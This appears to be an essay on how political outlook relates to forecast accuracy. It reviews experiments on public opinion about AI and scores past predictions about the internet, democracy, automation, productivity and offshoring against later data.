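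Payment can also distort answers, because a person who distrusts official statistics may give the answer they think the researchers will mark as correct. The gap then shrinks even though nobody's beliefs have converged. The football fans backed their own teams even with $50 at stake, which shows that some wishful thinking is sincere. Professional forecasters, whose jobs and reputations depend on accuracy, still differed by 0.4 points of growth under Republican presidents. Expressive responding probably explains much of the partisan gap in quick polls but little of it among professionals.

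### Experiments about AI

Since late 2025, a few researchers have begun to vary what people read about AI itself. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. People who read the positive message became more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for companies that adopt AI. Like the experiment by Battiston and colleagues on politicians' statements, this suggests that many people's views on AI are still easy to change and not yet fixed by strong partisan commitments.

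DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied AI as a source of evidence. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a mistaken belief about economic policy and discussed it with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first read a short message saying the system was biased against their party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's influence on their beliefs by 28%. This isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because an honest person who believes such a warning should trust the source less. A useful follow-up would tell people that the system was biased in favour of their party. Honest people would discount it then too, but partisans might not.

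Experiments that attach a party leader's name to a claim about AI would help explain the change in American opinion after Trump argued against slowing AI down. A 2023 study of 24 other policy issues is a good model. Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand showed 4,531 Americans arguments against the position of their own party's leader, Trump or Biden. Telling people the leader's position changed their opinions, often by more than the arguments did, but it didn't make them less responsive to the arguments. If the same is true of AI, Republicans who follow Trump on the pace of development should still be able to learn from evidence about AI's dangers.

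An experiment that ran from August to November 2026 addresses identity more directly. According to its registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, the researchers first asked people what they expected AI to do, then had some of them reflect on their economic identity. The main outcome is how people would divide a $100 donation between organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. This should show whether identity changes which consequences people care about, but not whether it changes their forecasts, because the researchers collected those first.

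Nobody appears to have published a test of solution aversion on AI risk. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposed regulations in their experiment, but they measured which ones people preferred, not whether a proposal changed people's view of the danger. The libertarians who expect catastrophe and ask for regulation they would normally oppose seem to be an exception, but they are a small and unusual group. Among the wider public, someone who dislikes government may well doubt that AI is dangerous when the proposed remedy is a licensing agency, and someone who distrusts companies may doubt it when the remedy is to let a few "responsible" firms stay ahead.

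Researchers could easily test for biased reasoning by giving everyone the same evidence about a danger from AI, pairing it at random with a remedy that appeals to the left or the right, and asking how likely the harm is if governments adopt no new policies. The question needs that condition because a remedy can change an honest forecast. People who think a licensing agency would work, for example, should lower their estimate of the danger if they learn that one is likely. The evidence should also come from a source that doesn't recommend the remedy, so that participants who dislike the remedy have no reason to trust the evidence less.

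The sample would need to be larger than Campbell and Kay's result suggests. Researchers would need only about 36 Republicans for each remedy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 33-point difference like the one Campbell and Kay found among Republicans. But first reports of an effect are often too large. If the true difference on AI were a third of that size, or 11 points, researchers would need about 320 Republicans for each remedy, and as many Democrats to test whether the effect works in both directions.

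## Predictions about the internet and democracy, and what happened

We also need forecasts old enough to check, because experiments can't show whose forecasts come true. In the 1990s, people of many political views wrote predictions about how the internet would affect government, freedom and public life. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. Enough has happened since to judge many of them.

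### What the optimists expected

Some of the boldest forecasts came from people who wanted less government. In 1994 the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank close to the Republican leader Newt Gingrich, published *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, subtitled "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". In it, Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) divided history into ages of farming, factories and knowledge. They argued that factories had favoured standard products and central control, but that computers make variety cheap and would create a society too complex for any bureaucracy to manage. They called it inevitable that government would therefore become "vastly smaller", perhaps by half or more.

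They also expected cyberspace to help hold a diverse society together. They argued that if 100 people want the same prize, they may fight over it, but if each wants something different, they can trade.

John Perry Barlow, a libertarian angry about a new American law that punished indecency online, went further. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), he told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace, because they ruled by physical force and people there had no bodies to coerce. He accused seven governments, including those of China, Russia, France and the United States, of trying to keep liberty out at their digital borders. Their barriers might work "for a small time", he wrote, but would fail once digital media were everywhere.

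Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was less openly political. In a 1995 magazine column that Elon University quotes, he wrote that the nation-state "may go away". In a speech reported in Tutt's *Europe lets kids down, says guru*, Negroponte said that people who had lived online would be free from prejudice. He also warned about invasions of privacy and data theft.

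American presidents of both parties shared the optimism. The Carnegie Endowment's *New Carnegie Book Shatters Conventional Wisdom About Impact of the Internet* (2003) quotes Ronald Reagan's belief that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism, as David brought down Goliath. Bill Clinton made the most detailed argument in March 2000, when he asked Congress to normalise trade with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO).

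Clinton (2000) predicted in his *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* that trade would loosen the Chinese Communist Party's control. State-owned firms had given people jobs, homes, schools and clinics. As those firms shrank, the Party would lose ways to control people's lives. Cheaper phones and computers would spread information, and people who could pursue their own ambitions would demand a greater say. He compared Chinese attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. He said that China joining the WTO didn't guarantee political reform, but he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

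### What the doubters expected

The best-known critics of this optimism were on the left. In a 1986 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that computers would mainly give more power and wealth to people who already had them. *The Californian Ideology*, by Barbrook and Cameron, attacked what they saw as a blend of hippie idealism and free-market economics. In *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Schneider (2023) interviewed Barbrook about the essay and its debt to Marx and Engels.

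Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that the American government had paid for much of the internet's early development, and they expected a mixture of state, business and amateur effort to continue. They feared a new apartheid between the "information-rich" and the "information-poor", because telephone companies were avoiding poor neighbourhoods and many people there couldn't afford to go online. They also noted that Singapore was building a fibre-optic network while trying to control what people read on it. Barlow expected Singapore's controls to fail.

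The lawyer Cass Sunstein, a liberal who later worked for Barack Obama, worried in his 2001 book *Republic.com* that people would use the internet to filter out views they disliked, and that like-minded people would push one another towards extremes.

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, thought the internet was oversold. In a 1995 *Newsweek* article that Elon University quotes, he dismissed the idea that digital networks would make government more democratic and wrote that "no computer network will change the way government works". He was more hopeful about charging for information online, and predicted in an interview with *Maclean's* that somebody would work out how to do it within ten years. *The Wall Street Journal* was doing so by 1997.

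Kalathil and Boas (2003), in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, tested the optimists' main assumption in eight countries: China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. They concluded that the internet does not necessarily threaten authoritarian governments, which can often limit it or use it for their own purposes.

### Eleven claims and a common standard

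Later writers have quoted the worst of these forecasts far more often than the rest, so the famous quotations alone would suggest that nearly every forecast failed. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) says people constantly rediscover and mock Stoll's article. *Newsweek* itself went through the article marking its errors in 2017. *What Did Bill Clinton Say about China's WTO Entry?* (2020) argues that Clinton's critics quote him selectively, but agrees that he was wrong about the internet.

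The table below therefore starts with nine of the most discussed authors or teams, then lists one or two of each one's clearest claims about the internet or its political effects, whether or not they came true. Each verdict is based on what the author wrote and on the state of the world by 2025, or by the author's own deadline if there was one. A claim counts as right if the outcome occurred, even if the internet didn't cause it.

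| Author | Stated politics | Claim | Horizon | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson and colleagues | Free-market | Government will become much smaller, perhaps by half or more | None | US federal spending rose from about 20% of the economy in 1994 to 23% in 2024 | Wrong so far |
| Barlow | Libertarian | Digital border controls will stop working | "A small time" | China still blocks many foreign sites | Wrong |
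| Negroponte | None | The nation-state may go away | None | None, since "may" allows either outcome | Too vague |
| Clinton | Democrat | China will have over 20 million internet addresses | End of 2000 | Official count of 22.5 million users | Right |
| Clinton | Democrat | Economic innovation and political empowerment will inevitably go together | None | China grew much richer, but Freedom House still rates it "Not Free" | Wrong so far |
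| Winner | Left | Computers will add to the power of those who already have it | None | A few firms dominate online, but many of them were new | Partly right |
| Barbrook and Cameron | Left | Cost will divide the information-rich from the information-poor | None | Internet use by income and country | Partly right |
| Stoll | None | No computer network will change the way government works | None | Americans file over 90% of individual tax returns electronically | Wrong |
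| Stoll | None | Digital networks will not make government more democratic | None | The average person lived under less democracy in 2024 than in 1995 | Right so far |
| Sunstein | Liberal | People will filter out opposing views and become more extreme | None | Studies of news reading and polarisation | Partly right |
| Kalathil and Boas | None | The internet does not necessarily threaten authoritarian rule | None | Freedom House has rated none of their eight countries "Free" since | Right |

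Of the five claims from optimists, three were wrong, one was right and one was too vague to score. Of the six from doubters, two were right, three were partly right and one was wrong. Optimists and doubters did not divide neatly into left and right. Clinton was a centre-left optimist, and doubters on the right included Gertrude Himmelfarb, a neoconservative historian who complained in 1996 that the internet made every source seem equally authoritative. Her complaint is hard to score, so the table has no right-wing doubter and can't show whether the left or the right was more accurate overall.

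The doubters may seem to have had an easier task, because they mostly predicted that power would stay where it was. But that isn't always a safe bet. Suppose that 2% of authoritarian governments give way to democracy each year, which is probably about right for recent decades. Over 20 years, each of the eight governments that Kalathil and Boas studied would have had a

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33, or 33%

chance of doing so, and we would expect two or three of them to have become democracies. Egypt and Burma did begin to change, but their armies took power again.

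These verdicts also depend heavily on China. Barlow's claim, Clinton's political claim and, in part, Kalathil and Boas's claim are about whether the Chinese government could control the internet. If the Communist Party had fallen in 2005, all three verdicts would probably be different.

Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. If Clinton's "inevitably" means a probability of 95%, his claim about political empowerment gets a terrible Brier score of 0.95² = 0.90. If his hedges mean he thought the chance was about 60%, the score is 0.36. A week before the speech, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he said that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. He also claimed that admitting China would move it towards freedom faster than shutting it out. We can't score that comparison, because Congress approved the trade bill and we can't see what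 would have happened otherwise.

Doubters can get too much credit as well. According to the abstract of *The Internet Revolution*, a later edition of Barbrook and Cameron's essay, the corporate takeover of the internet proved them right. *The Californian Ideology Revisited* connects today's social media to their "electronic agora", a place where people can speak freely without government. But in the original essay, the agora is mainly a hope that Barbrook and Cameron attribute to other people.

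Their clearest worry was unequal access. In 2000, about a third of Americans with household incomes below $30,000 used the internet, compared with about four-fifths of those with incomes above $75,000. By 2021, the figures were 86% and 99%. The divide narrowed greatly in the country they were writing about but was still wide between countries, and only 53.6% of people worldwide were online in 2019.

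### Why censorship survived

Clinton was right about how fast the internet would spread. By May 2000 he was already citing 20 million Chinese users. But the Chinese government controlled the network far better than he or Barlow expected. It blocked foreign sites and made Chinese companies responsible for what their users posted.

The Chinese government also didn't need to suppress everything. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied millions of Chinese social media posts for a 2013 paper and found that censors left up much criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to gather and act together. This was more manageable than trying to stop all unwelcome speech, which might indeed have been impossible.

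In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested another part of Clinton's argument. They gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around the censorship and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half the students who received the tools didn't use them, and the others spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also paid some students for correct answers to quizzes about foreign news, to encourage them to read it. Those students kept reading after the payments stopped and became more sceptical of the Chinese government.

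Information therefore changed minds, as Clinton had expected, but access alone did not lead people to look for it. The students who learned more also passed on little of what they had learned to their friends. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people could get around it.

### What happened elsewhere

The optimists' theory worked better where governments didn't censor the internet. In a 2021 paper, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared the spread of fast mobile internet with the opinions of more than 800,000 people in 116 countries. On average, people's confidence in their government fell as coverage reached their area, but only where the internet was uncensored. The effect was larger where the government censored the traditional press. Mobile internet also made people more aware of corruption where there was more of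 it.

This is close to what Barlow hoped for, since people with uncensored access learned things their rulers would have preferred to hide. But it didn't always strengthen the parties he might have liked. In Europe, voters who lost confidence in their governments turned mostly to populist parties.

A 2023 review by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues covered 496 studies of digital media and democracy. Overall, the studies linked digital media to more political participation and knowledge, but also to less trust, more populism and more polarisation. The benefits appeared most clearly in autocracies and newer democracies, and the harms in established democracies. Optimists and doubters were each right about some effects. Most of the studies found only correlations, so digital media may not have caused all of these changes.

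The evidence for Sunstein's forecast is especially mixed. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet least. But when Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to give up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, the participants' views on policy became less polarised, and they knew less about the news. Online media probably add to polarisation, but other causes must matter too.

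How accurate the optimists look can depend on when they are judged. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, mostly recorded gains in the 1990s and early 2000s, so their forecasts would have looked better in 2005. Since then, it has recorded more countries declining than improving year after year. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, estimates that by 2024 the level of democracy experienced by the average person had fallen back to its 1985 level. These declines count against forecasts of a freer world, but they don't show that the internet made the world less free.

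### Larger collections of forecasts

The predictions of a few famous authors don't show how accurate people were in general. Janna Anderson and 65 students built the Elon database by searching books, articles and speeches in nearly 500 publications and collecting every prediction they found, so it is much broader than a list of well-known mistakes. Elon University acknowledges that Negroponte and Bill Gates are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The team sorted people by occupation, not politics, and did not mark predictions as right or wrong.

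According to Elon University, most commentators in the database who addressed the subject expected online networks to increase social trust and civic involvement. They also expected governments and businesses to use networks for surveillance. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American and British intelligence agencies showed that they were right about surveillance. But the share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted was about a third in 1994 and slightly lower 20 years later.

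Some forecasts in the database may also be linked to politics. People who doubted that anyone would attack computer networks tended to oppose government regulation, such as plans to give officials a way to read encrypted messages. This is Elon's impression from reading the statements, not a statistical result. The pattern could reflect solution aversion, since these people disliked a remedy that officials were proposing for the threat. They might also have had an honest reason for their doubt, such as a belief that strong encryption would keep networks safe.

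From 2004, the Elon centre and Pew Research Center also asked experts what they expected, so their answers can be counted. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) looked back at eight forecasts about 2020, six of which are in this table.

| Statement about 2020 | Asked in | Experts' answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile communications will be available to anyone, anywhere, very cheaply | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | 93% of people had 3G coverage or better, but prices varied enormously |
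| English will displace some languages online | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | English still led, but other languages remained active |
| People will be more tolerant, largely because of the internet | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | No general rise, though attitudes to some groups improved |
| The internet will have made people more intelligent | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | No agreed way to measure it |
| Institutions will be much more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Mixed |
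| Western firms will face penalties for helping repressive governments to block or monitor protesters | 2011 | 51% agreed | Some firms helped governments to censor critics |

The experts predicted mobile networks and languages fairly well, but did worse on how institutions and companies would behave. The question about companies offered two scenarios, and 34% of experts chose the one in which Western firms would profit from censoring their services for authoritarian governments. Vogels and colleagues think neither scenario fully came true. Governments also used a cruder method of control than either scenario described, shutting down the internet 213 times in 33 countries during 2019.

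The prediction about tolerance is hard to score. The doubters were right about the scenario as written, because it required declines in violence, sectarian conflict and hate crime, and there was no general decline. But Christine Boese, one of the doubters, pointed out in 2020 that acceptance of gay marriage had spread remarkably fast in the United States. She had expected people at both extremes to find more support online, and she thought that had happened.

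Some of the statements also bundled several forecasts together. The one about institutions covered governments, businesses, non-profits and other organisations, and said that each would become both more efficient and more responsive. That makes eight separate claims. Even if each had a 90% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all eight would be true was only

0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43%

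Claims like these tend to be true or false together, which raises the figure, but the 72% who agreed probably responded to a general picture of progress rather than checking each part.

Vogels and colleagues say their experts don't represent any larger group. The organisers invited people from government, technology businesses, think tanks and universities, and participation was voluntary. Different people answered in different years. Experts who enjoy discussing the future of the internet may well expect more from it than others do. Vogels and colleagues also don't explain how they chose their eight topics from the many they asked about.

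Nobody appears to have compared the accuracy of forecasters with different politics in either collection. The Elon database names its forecasters, so researchers could look up their party registrations and donations, as Kay and colleagues did with economists. They could then have people judge whether each prediction came true without knowing who made it. If they could identify the politics of 400 of the 1,000 forecasters, half on each side, and scored one prediction from each, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 14 percentage points. They would need to group predictions that depend on the same events, which would make the test less sensitive.

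### Which assumptions failed

Three of the four wrong claims in the table failed mainly for political reasons. Dyson and colleagues were right that computers would become cheap, powerful and universal, but they assumed that the size of government depends on how an economy produces things. Much of the American government's spending goes to pensions and health care, which people still want now that they have the internet.

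Barlow made a technical mistake when he wrote that there was no matter in cyberspace, because data travels through cables and computers that governments can reach. His larger mistake was political. Internet companies have offices, employees and bank accounts, so a government can control much of what happens online by threatening them. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in the American law that had provoked him, so a branch of government protected the freedom that he thought needed no government.

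Clinton assumed that the Communist Party would have to choose between growth and control, and that people with access to information would seek it out. Both assumptions were about how people and governments behave. Stoll's doubts about the internet's effect on democracy have held up better than his doubts about computers, where his mistake was technical. He had used the network for so long that he judged it by what it could do in 1995, when it was slow, disorganised and hard to search.

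The partly correct forecasts contain smaller mistakes of both kinds. Barbrook and Cameron underestimated how cheap access would become. Winner didn't foresee that students and other outsiders would start some of the most powerful companies. Sunstein expected people to choose their own filters, but companies' algorithms now do much of the filtering. Boese said in 2020 that such personalised feeds had not been a powerful force when she made her forecast in 2007–08.

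Some of the experts Vogels and colleagues interviewed admitted similar oversights. Louis Nauges, who had correctly expected mobile internet to dominate, said he had paid more attention to technology than to its effects on society. Jamais Cascio said that he and many others had welcomed the internet's ability to connect marginalised people, forgetting that some groups are marginalised because they do harm.

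In most of these cases, the error also supported a policy the author wanted. Dyson and colleagues wanted deregulation and forecast that government would shrink. Barlow wanted governments to leave the internet alone and forecast that their controls would fail. Clinton wanted votes for a trade bill and forecast that trade would bring freedom. Barbrook and Cameron wanted public investment in networks and underestimated how far falling prices would spread access without it. These errors could have come from motivated reasoning or from sincere belief in a theory that failed. The forecasts were also meant to persuade, so their authors may have been less certain in private.

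Reagan, Clinton and Barlow all made the most consequential error, which was to believe that new technology would defeat authoritarian governments. They had different politics but agreed that free markets and free information would strengthen each other. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would not have revealed the error, because people in both parties made it.

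## Predictions about computers, the internet and work, and what happened

Economic predictions are easier to score than predictions about democracy, because governments have published figures on jobs, output and prices for decades. In the 1990s and 2000s, different writers looked at the same advances in computing and predicted mass unemployment, a worldwide boom, very little change, or the loss of tens of millions of office jobs to other countries.

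### The end of work

Jeremy Rifkin, an American economist and campaigner, made the gloomiest prediction in his 1995 book *The End of Work*. A summary by his own organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, describes a new phase of history with a "steady and inevitable decline of jobs". Rifkin estimated that automation could displace as many as 90 million of the 124 million jobs in the United States, according to Elon University. He also listed occupations heading for "virtual extinction", including secretaries, sales clerks, bank tellers, telephone operators, librarians and middle managers.

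Rifkin accepted that machines had created new jobs in the past, but said they would not this time. He argued that computers were replacing people in nearly every industry at once, so no growing industry could hire those who lost their jobs. He also thought unemployment would cause more unemployment, because people without wages can't buy what the machines produce. His outlook was broadly left-wing, and he wanted society to share the gains from productivity through a 30-hour week and tax credits for voluntary work. *Capitalism without work?*, published in the socialist newspaper *Green Left*, describes his account of job destruction as illuminating but his remedies as far too weak.

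Rifkin's forecast of lasting mass unemployment was wrong. US unemployment averaged 5.6% in 1995, 4.0% in 2000, 9.6% in 2010 after the financial crisis, and 4.0% in 2024. The number of people in work rose from about 125 million in 1995 to 161 million in 2024. Among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students or retired, about 80% had a job in 1995 and 81% in 2024. The US government never adopted the 30-hour week he proposed, so his remedies don't explain why mass unemployment didn't happen.

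Rifkin was more accurate about some occupations. Telephone operators have almost disappeared, and banks employ far fewer tellers. But in a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel shows that the number of retail salespeople rose from 3.7 million in 1999 to 4.2 million in 2009. Computers did eliminate some kinds of work, as Rifkin predicted, but he was wrong that nothing would replace them. strategy+business' *The End of Work Revisited* shows that he later repeated his argument that employment would fall as productivity rose.

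### The Long Boom

In July 1997 the technology magazine *Wired* published "The Long Boom", in which the futurist Peter Schwartz and the journalist Peter Leyden described 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. They expected new technology and open markets to reinforce each other. Dunn (2022) calls this "a smug neoliberal fantasy" in *The end of the Long Boom*.

Their clearest numerical forecast, which Wibbels quotes in *Wired Magazine 1997*, was that growth could eventually double the world economy every dozen years. At that rate, 5.9% a year, the economy would more than quadruple in 25 years. It actually grew to a little more than double its size. In a later book, Schwartz, Leyden and Joel Hyatt described sustainable growth of 4% to 6% with no inflation, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20-Year Boom*. American growth has averaged a little over 2%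 since. They were more accurate about poverty. The share of people worldwide in extreme poverty fell from about three in ten in 1997 to about one in ten in 2022, largely because of growth in Asia.

In a sidebar, *Ten Scenario Spoilers*, Schwartz and Leyden listed ten things that could cut the boom short. People still share the list online, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirms it is genuine. The table scores each item by what had happened by 2022, when the 25 years ended.

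| What could go wrong | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China enter a new Cold War, close to a real one | Tariffs, limits on chip exports and tension over Taiwan, but still a great deal of trade | Partly |
| New technologies don't raise productivity as expected | Productivity growth rose until about 2004, then fell back | Partly |
| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or threatens Europe | Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 | Yes |
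| European integration grinds to a halt | The European Union grew from 15 members to 27, although Britain left | No |
| Climate change disrupts food supplies | The climate warmed and food prices jumped several times, partly for other reasons | Partly |
| Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | Fear of terrorism rose after 2001, but crime fell in the US | Partly |
| Pollution causes a dramatic rise in cancer | No such rise | No |
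| Energy prices soar and alternatives fail to appear | Oil passed $140 a barrel in 2008, but solar and wind power became cheap | Partly |
| A plague kills more than 200 million people | Covid-19 killed roughly 20 million | Partly |
| A cultural backlash stops progress | Populist parties gained support, but progress didn't stop | Partly |

Only one item clearly happened as written, seven happened in part and two didn't happen. But the political scientist David Karpf writes in *The Curse of the Long Boom* that basically all of them came true. The disagreement is mostly about how literally to read the list. For example, a pandemic that killed 20 million people was a catastrophe, but a tenth of the size that Schwartz and Leyden described.

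Schwartz and Leyden called the boom "one possible future", which could excuse their being wrong. An article on The Good Men Project objects that futurists normally describe several scenarios, and that by promoting only one, they turned it into a forecast. Their own list of ten problems also suggests that they should have been less confident. If each problem had an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one was 65%.

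### Krugman and the fax machine

The best-known doubter was Paul Krugman, a liberal economist who later won a Nobel Prize. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, a June 1998 article for the technology magazine *Red Herring*, he predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically. He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's.

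Krugman was disputing Metcalfe's law, which values a network by the number of possible connections between its users. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred people can form 4,950, so a network's value should grow much faster than its membership. He argued that most of those connections are worthless because most people have nothing to say to each other. A conservative could have made this argument about technology and human behaviour just as easily.

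In the same article, Krugman also predicted that productivity would drop sharply in 1998 and that inflation would exceed 3% in 1999 (quoted in Bostrom, 2000). Productivity instead grew by about 3% in 1998, and inflation in 1999 was 2.2%. He expected jobs for computer specialists to grow more slowly and then decline (quoted in Econlib, 2014). The number of computer programmers did fall by 30% between 1999 and 2009, but computer and mathematical jobs as a whole rose from about 2.6 million to 3.3 million.

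Krugman explained the fax machine remark in 2013, after critics used it to dismiss his doubts about Bitcoin. In *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet Quote*, he told Business Insider that he had written it for the *New York Times Magazine*'s 100th anniversary, in a piece meant to provoke thought, not to forecast carefully. Snopes found that he had confused two articles. The anniversary piece, published in 1996, didn't mention the fax machine, and the *Red Herring* article, which did, presented its claims as predictions. He admitted more directly that he had been wrong to doubt a coming productivity boom, in a passage quoted by Econlib, a free-market site that has often criticised him.

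BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends the economic half of the remark. Measured productivity was disappointing for many years, but mostly after 2005, the date Krugman chose. A better defence is that much of the earlier boom came from making and using computers, not from the internet, and that online sales were still under 3% of American retail sales in 2005. His forecast was still wrong, because by then email and the web had changed business more than the fax machine ever did.

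### The new economy and the productivity figures

Krugman's forecasts were part of a wider dispute about whether computers had created a "new economy" that could grow faster without inflation. Bill Clinton's economic advisers thought they had, as did Alan Greenspan, the Republican chair of the Federal Reserve. They could point to a 2000 study by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, which attributed about two-thirds of the recent acceleration in productivity to information technology.

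In a 2000 paper, the economist Robert Gordon accepted that productivity was growing faster, but argued that the lasting improvement was mostly confined to the roughly 12% of the economy that manufactured durable goods, including computers. He thought some of the remaining acceleration came from the economic boom and would fade. He also doubted that the internet could match electricity, the car or indoor plumbing, since much of what people did online replaced something they could already do.

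Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and 1.5% a year from 2004 to 2019. For the first few years after Gordon's paper, the optimists were right. Productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession, and the gains spread to shops and wholesalers. By 2003 Gordon himself was writing about "exploding" productivity growth. But anyone who had expected 3% growth to continue after 2004 would have overestimated output per hour in 2019 by

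1.03¹⁵ / 1.015¹⁵ − 1 = 0.25, or 25%

Gordon was therefore too pessimistic about the next four years and broadly right about the 15 after that. The optimists were right that computers had raised growth, but any who thought the higher rate was permanent were wrong. Their disagreement resembles the current one over AI and productivity, in which economists also have to guess how widely the gains will spread and how long they will last.

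Doubters in the late 1990s also relied on growth figures that were too low. Wyatt (2010) notes in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* that government statisticians later raised their estimate of average annual economic growth for 1986–1996 from 2.3% to 2.9%. Some of the doubters' pessimism may therefore have come from the data rather than their outlook.

### Jobs that could move abroad

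By the mid-2000s, fast internet connections let workers in India answer American phones and write American software. Alan Blinder, an economist who had worked for Clinton and been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought this could become a new industrial revolution. He made the argument in *Offshoring*, a 2006 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, and estimated that companies might be able to move 42 to 56 million American jobs abroad, roughly 30–40% of all jobs.

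He based that estimate on broad industries, which was crude. A hospital employs nurses, who have to be there, and people who type up medical records, who don't. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) therefore rated 817 occupations separately, using a government database of what people in each occupation do. He asked up to three questions about each one:

1. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States? If so, the job is almost impossible to move. Examples are child care workers and taxi drivers.
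2. If not, does the worker have to be near the rest of their work unit? If not, the job is easy to move. Examples are programmers and data entry clerks.
3. If they do have to be near their unit, does the whole unit have to be in the United States? Factory workers can move with their factory, but shipping clerks usually can't.

| Category | Occupations | Jobs in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 59 | 8.2 million |
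| Offshorable | 151 | 20.7 million |
| Hard to offshore | 74 | 8.8 million |
| Almost impossible to offshore | 533 | 92.6 million |

The first two categories contain 22% of the 130.3 million jobs and all three contain 29%, which are the low and high ends of Blinder's published range. He relied on judgement because another economist's mechanical method had given absurd results, such as rating lawyers as far easier to move abroad than data entry clerks. But he warned that a researcher who rates jobs by hand can unconsciously fit the ratings to their beliefs. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, checked the result by surveying workers about their own jobs and found that about 25% were offshorable, within his earlier range.

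The estimate describes how many jobs companies could offshore within a decade or two. Blinder wrote in the paper's abstract, "I make no estimate of how many jobs will actually be offshored." Critics often ignored this distinction. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), from ITIF, a think tank that favours new technology, took the *Foreign Affairs* essay to mean that one in three American jobs was likely to go overseas.

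Blinder did make a forecast in a June 2007 paper, *Offshoring*. He suspected that a painful transition lasting decades would cost Americans "not just millions but tens of millions of jobs". That figure counted lost jobs without subtracting new ones, and he did not expect mass unemployment. He also wasn't arguing for protectionism, and Deeshaa's *Blinder on Offshoring* (2007) quotes him calling himself "a free trader down to my toes". He thought economists paid too much attention to how well an economy works after it has adjusted, and too little to what happens to workers in the meantime.

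Blinder's free-market critics agreed with him about the technology and the benefits of trade, but were more confident that workers would easily find new jobs. A letter published by Cafe Hayek (2007) argued that if capital left for India or China, investors would soon find new uses for skilled American workers.

### What happened to the offshorable jobs

A forecast of actual losses needs one more number than Blinder's estimate provides:

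jobs moved = jobs that could move × share that companies do move

If 25% of 130 million jobs could move abroad, the pool was about 33 million jobs. The research firm Forrester predicted that 3.4 million service jobs would go abroad by 2015, about 10% of that pool. For 20 million jobs to be lost, about 60% of the pool would have to move, unless it grew, as Blinder expected. His ratings don't indicate which share is more likely, because that depends on wages, management, law and customers.

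Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's ratings of how easily jobs could be offshored with later employment in 414 occupations. Over about a decade, the jobs Blinder rated most offshorable grew no more slowly than the rest, but working from home increased most in those jobs. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do from a distance, but American companies often let the kind of workers they already employed do it from home.

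Ozimek wrote the study for Upwork, which runs an online market for remote work and so benefits from good news about it. The comparison also can't rule out job losses from offshoring, because an occupation can lose jobs to India and still grow. In *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, Liu and Trefler (2019) looked for the effects of offshoring more directly by studying American white-collar workers as service imports from China and India grew. They found that moves into unemployment rose by 0.9 percentage points, which they considered large, and that the earnings of people who stayed in the same occupation fell by only 2.3%.

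Some highly offshorable occupations did shrink. In Handel's figures, the combined number of programmers, telemarketers and reservation agents in the United States fell from about 937,000 in 2008 to 477,000 in 2019. Offshoring was only one possible cause. Customers began to book their own flights online, many people who write software are now called developers instead of programmers, and the law limits telemarketing calls.

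Blinder's claim about which work could move abroad has held up well. Far fewer jobs seem to have moved so far than the tens of millions he suspected would, although the decades he allowed aren't over.

### From "could" to "will" again

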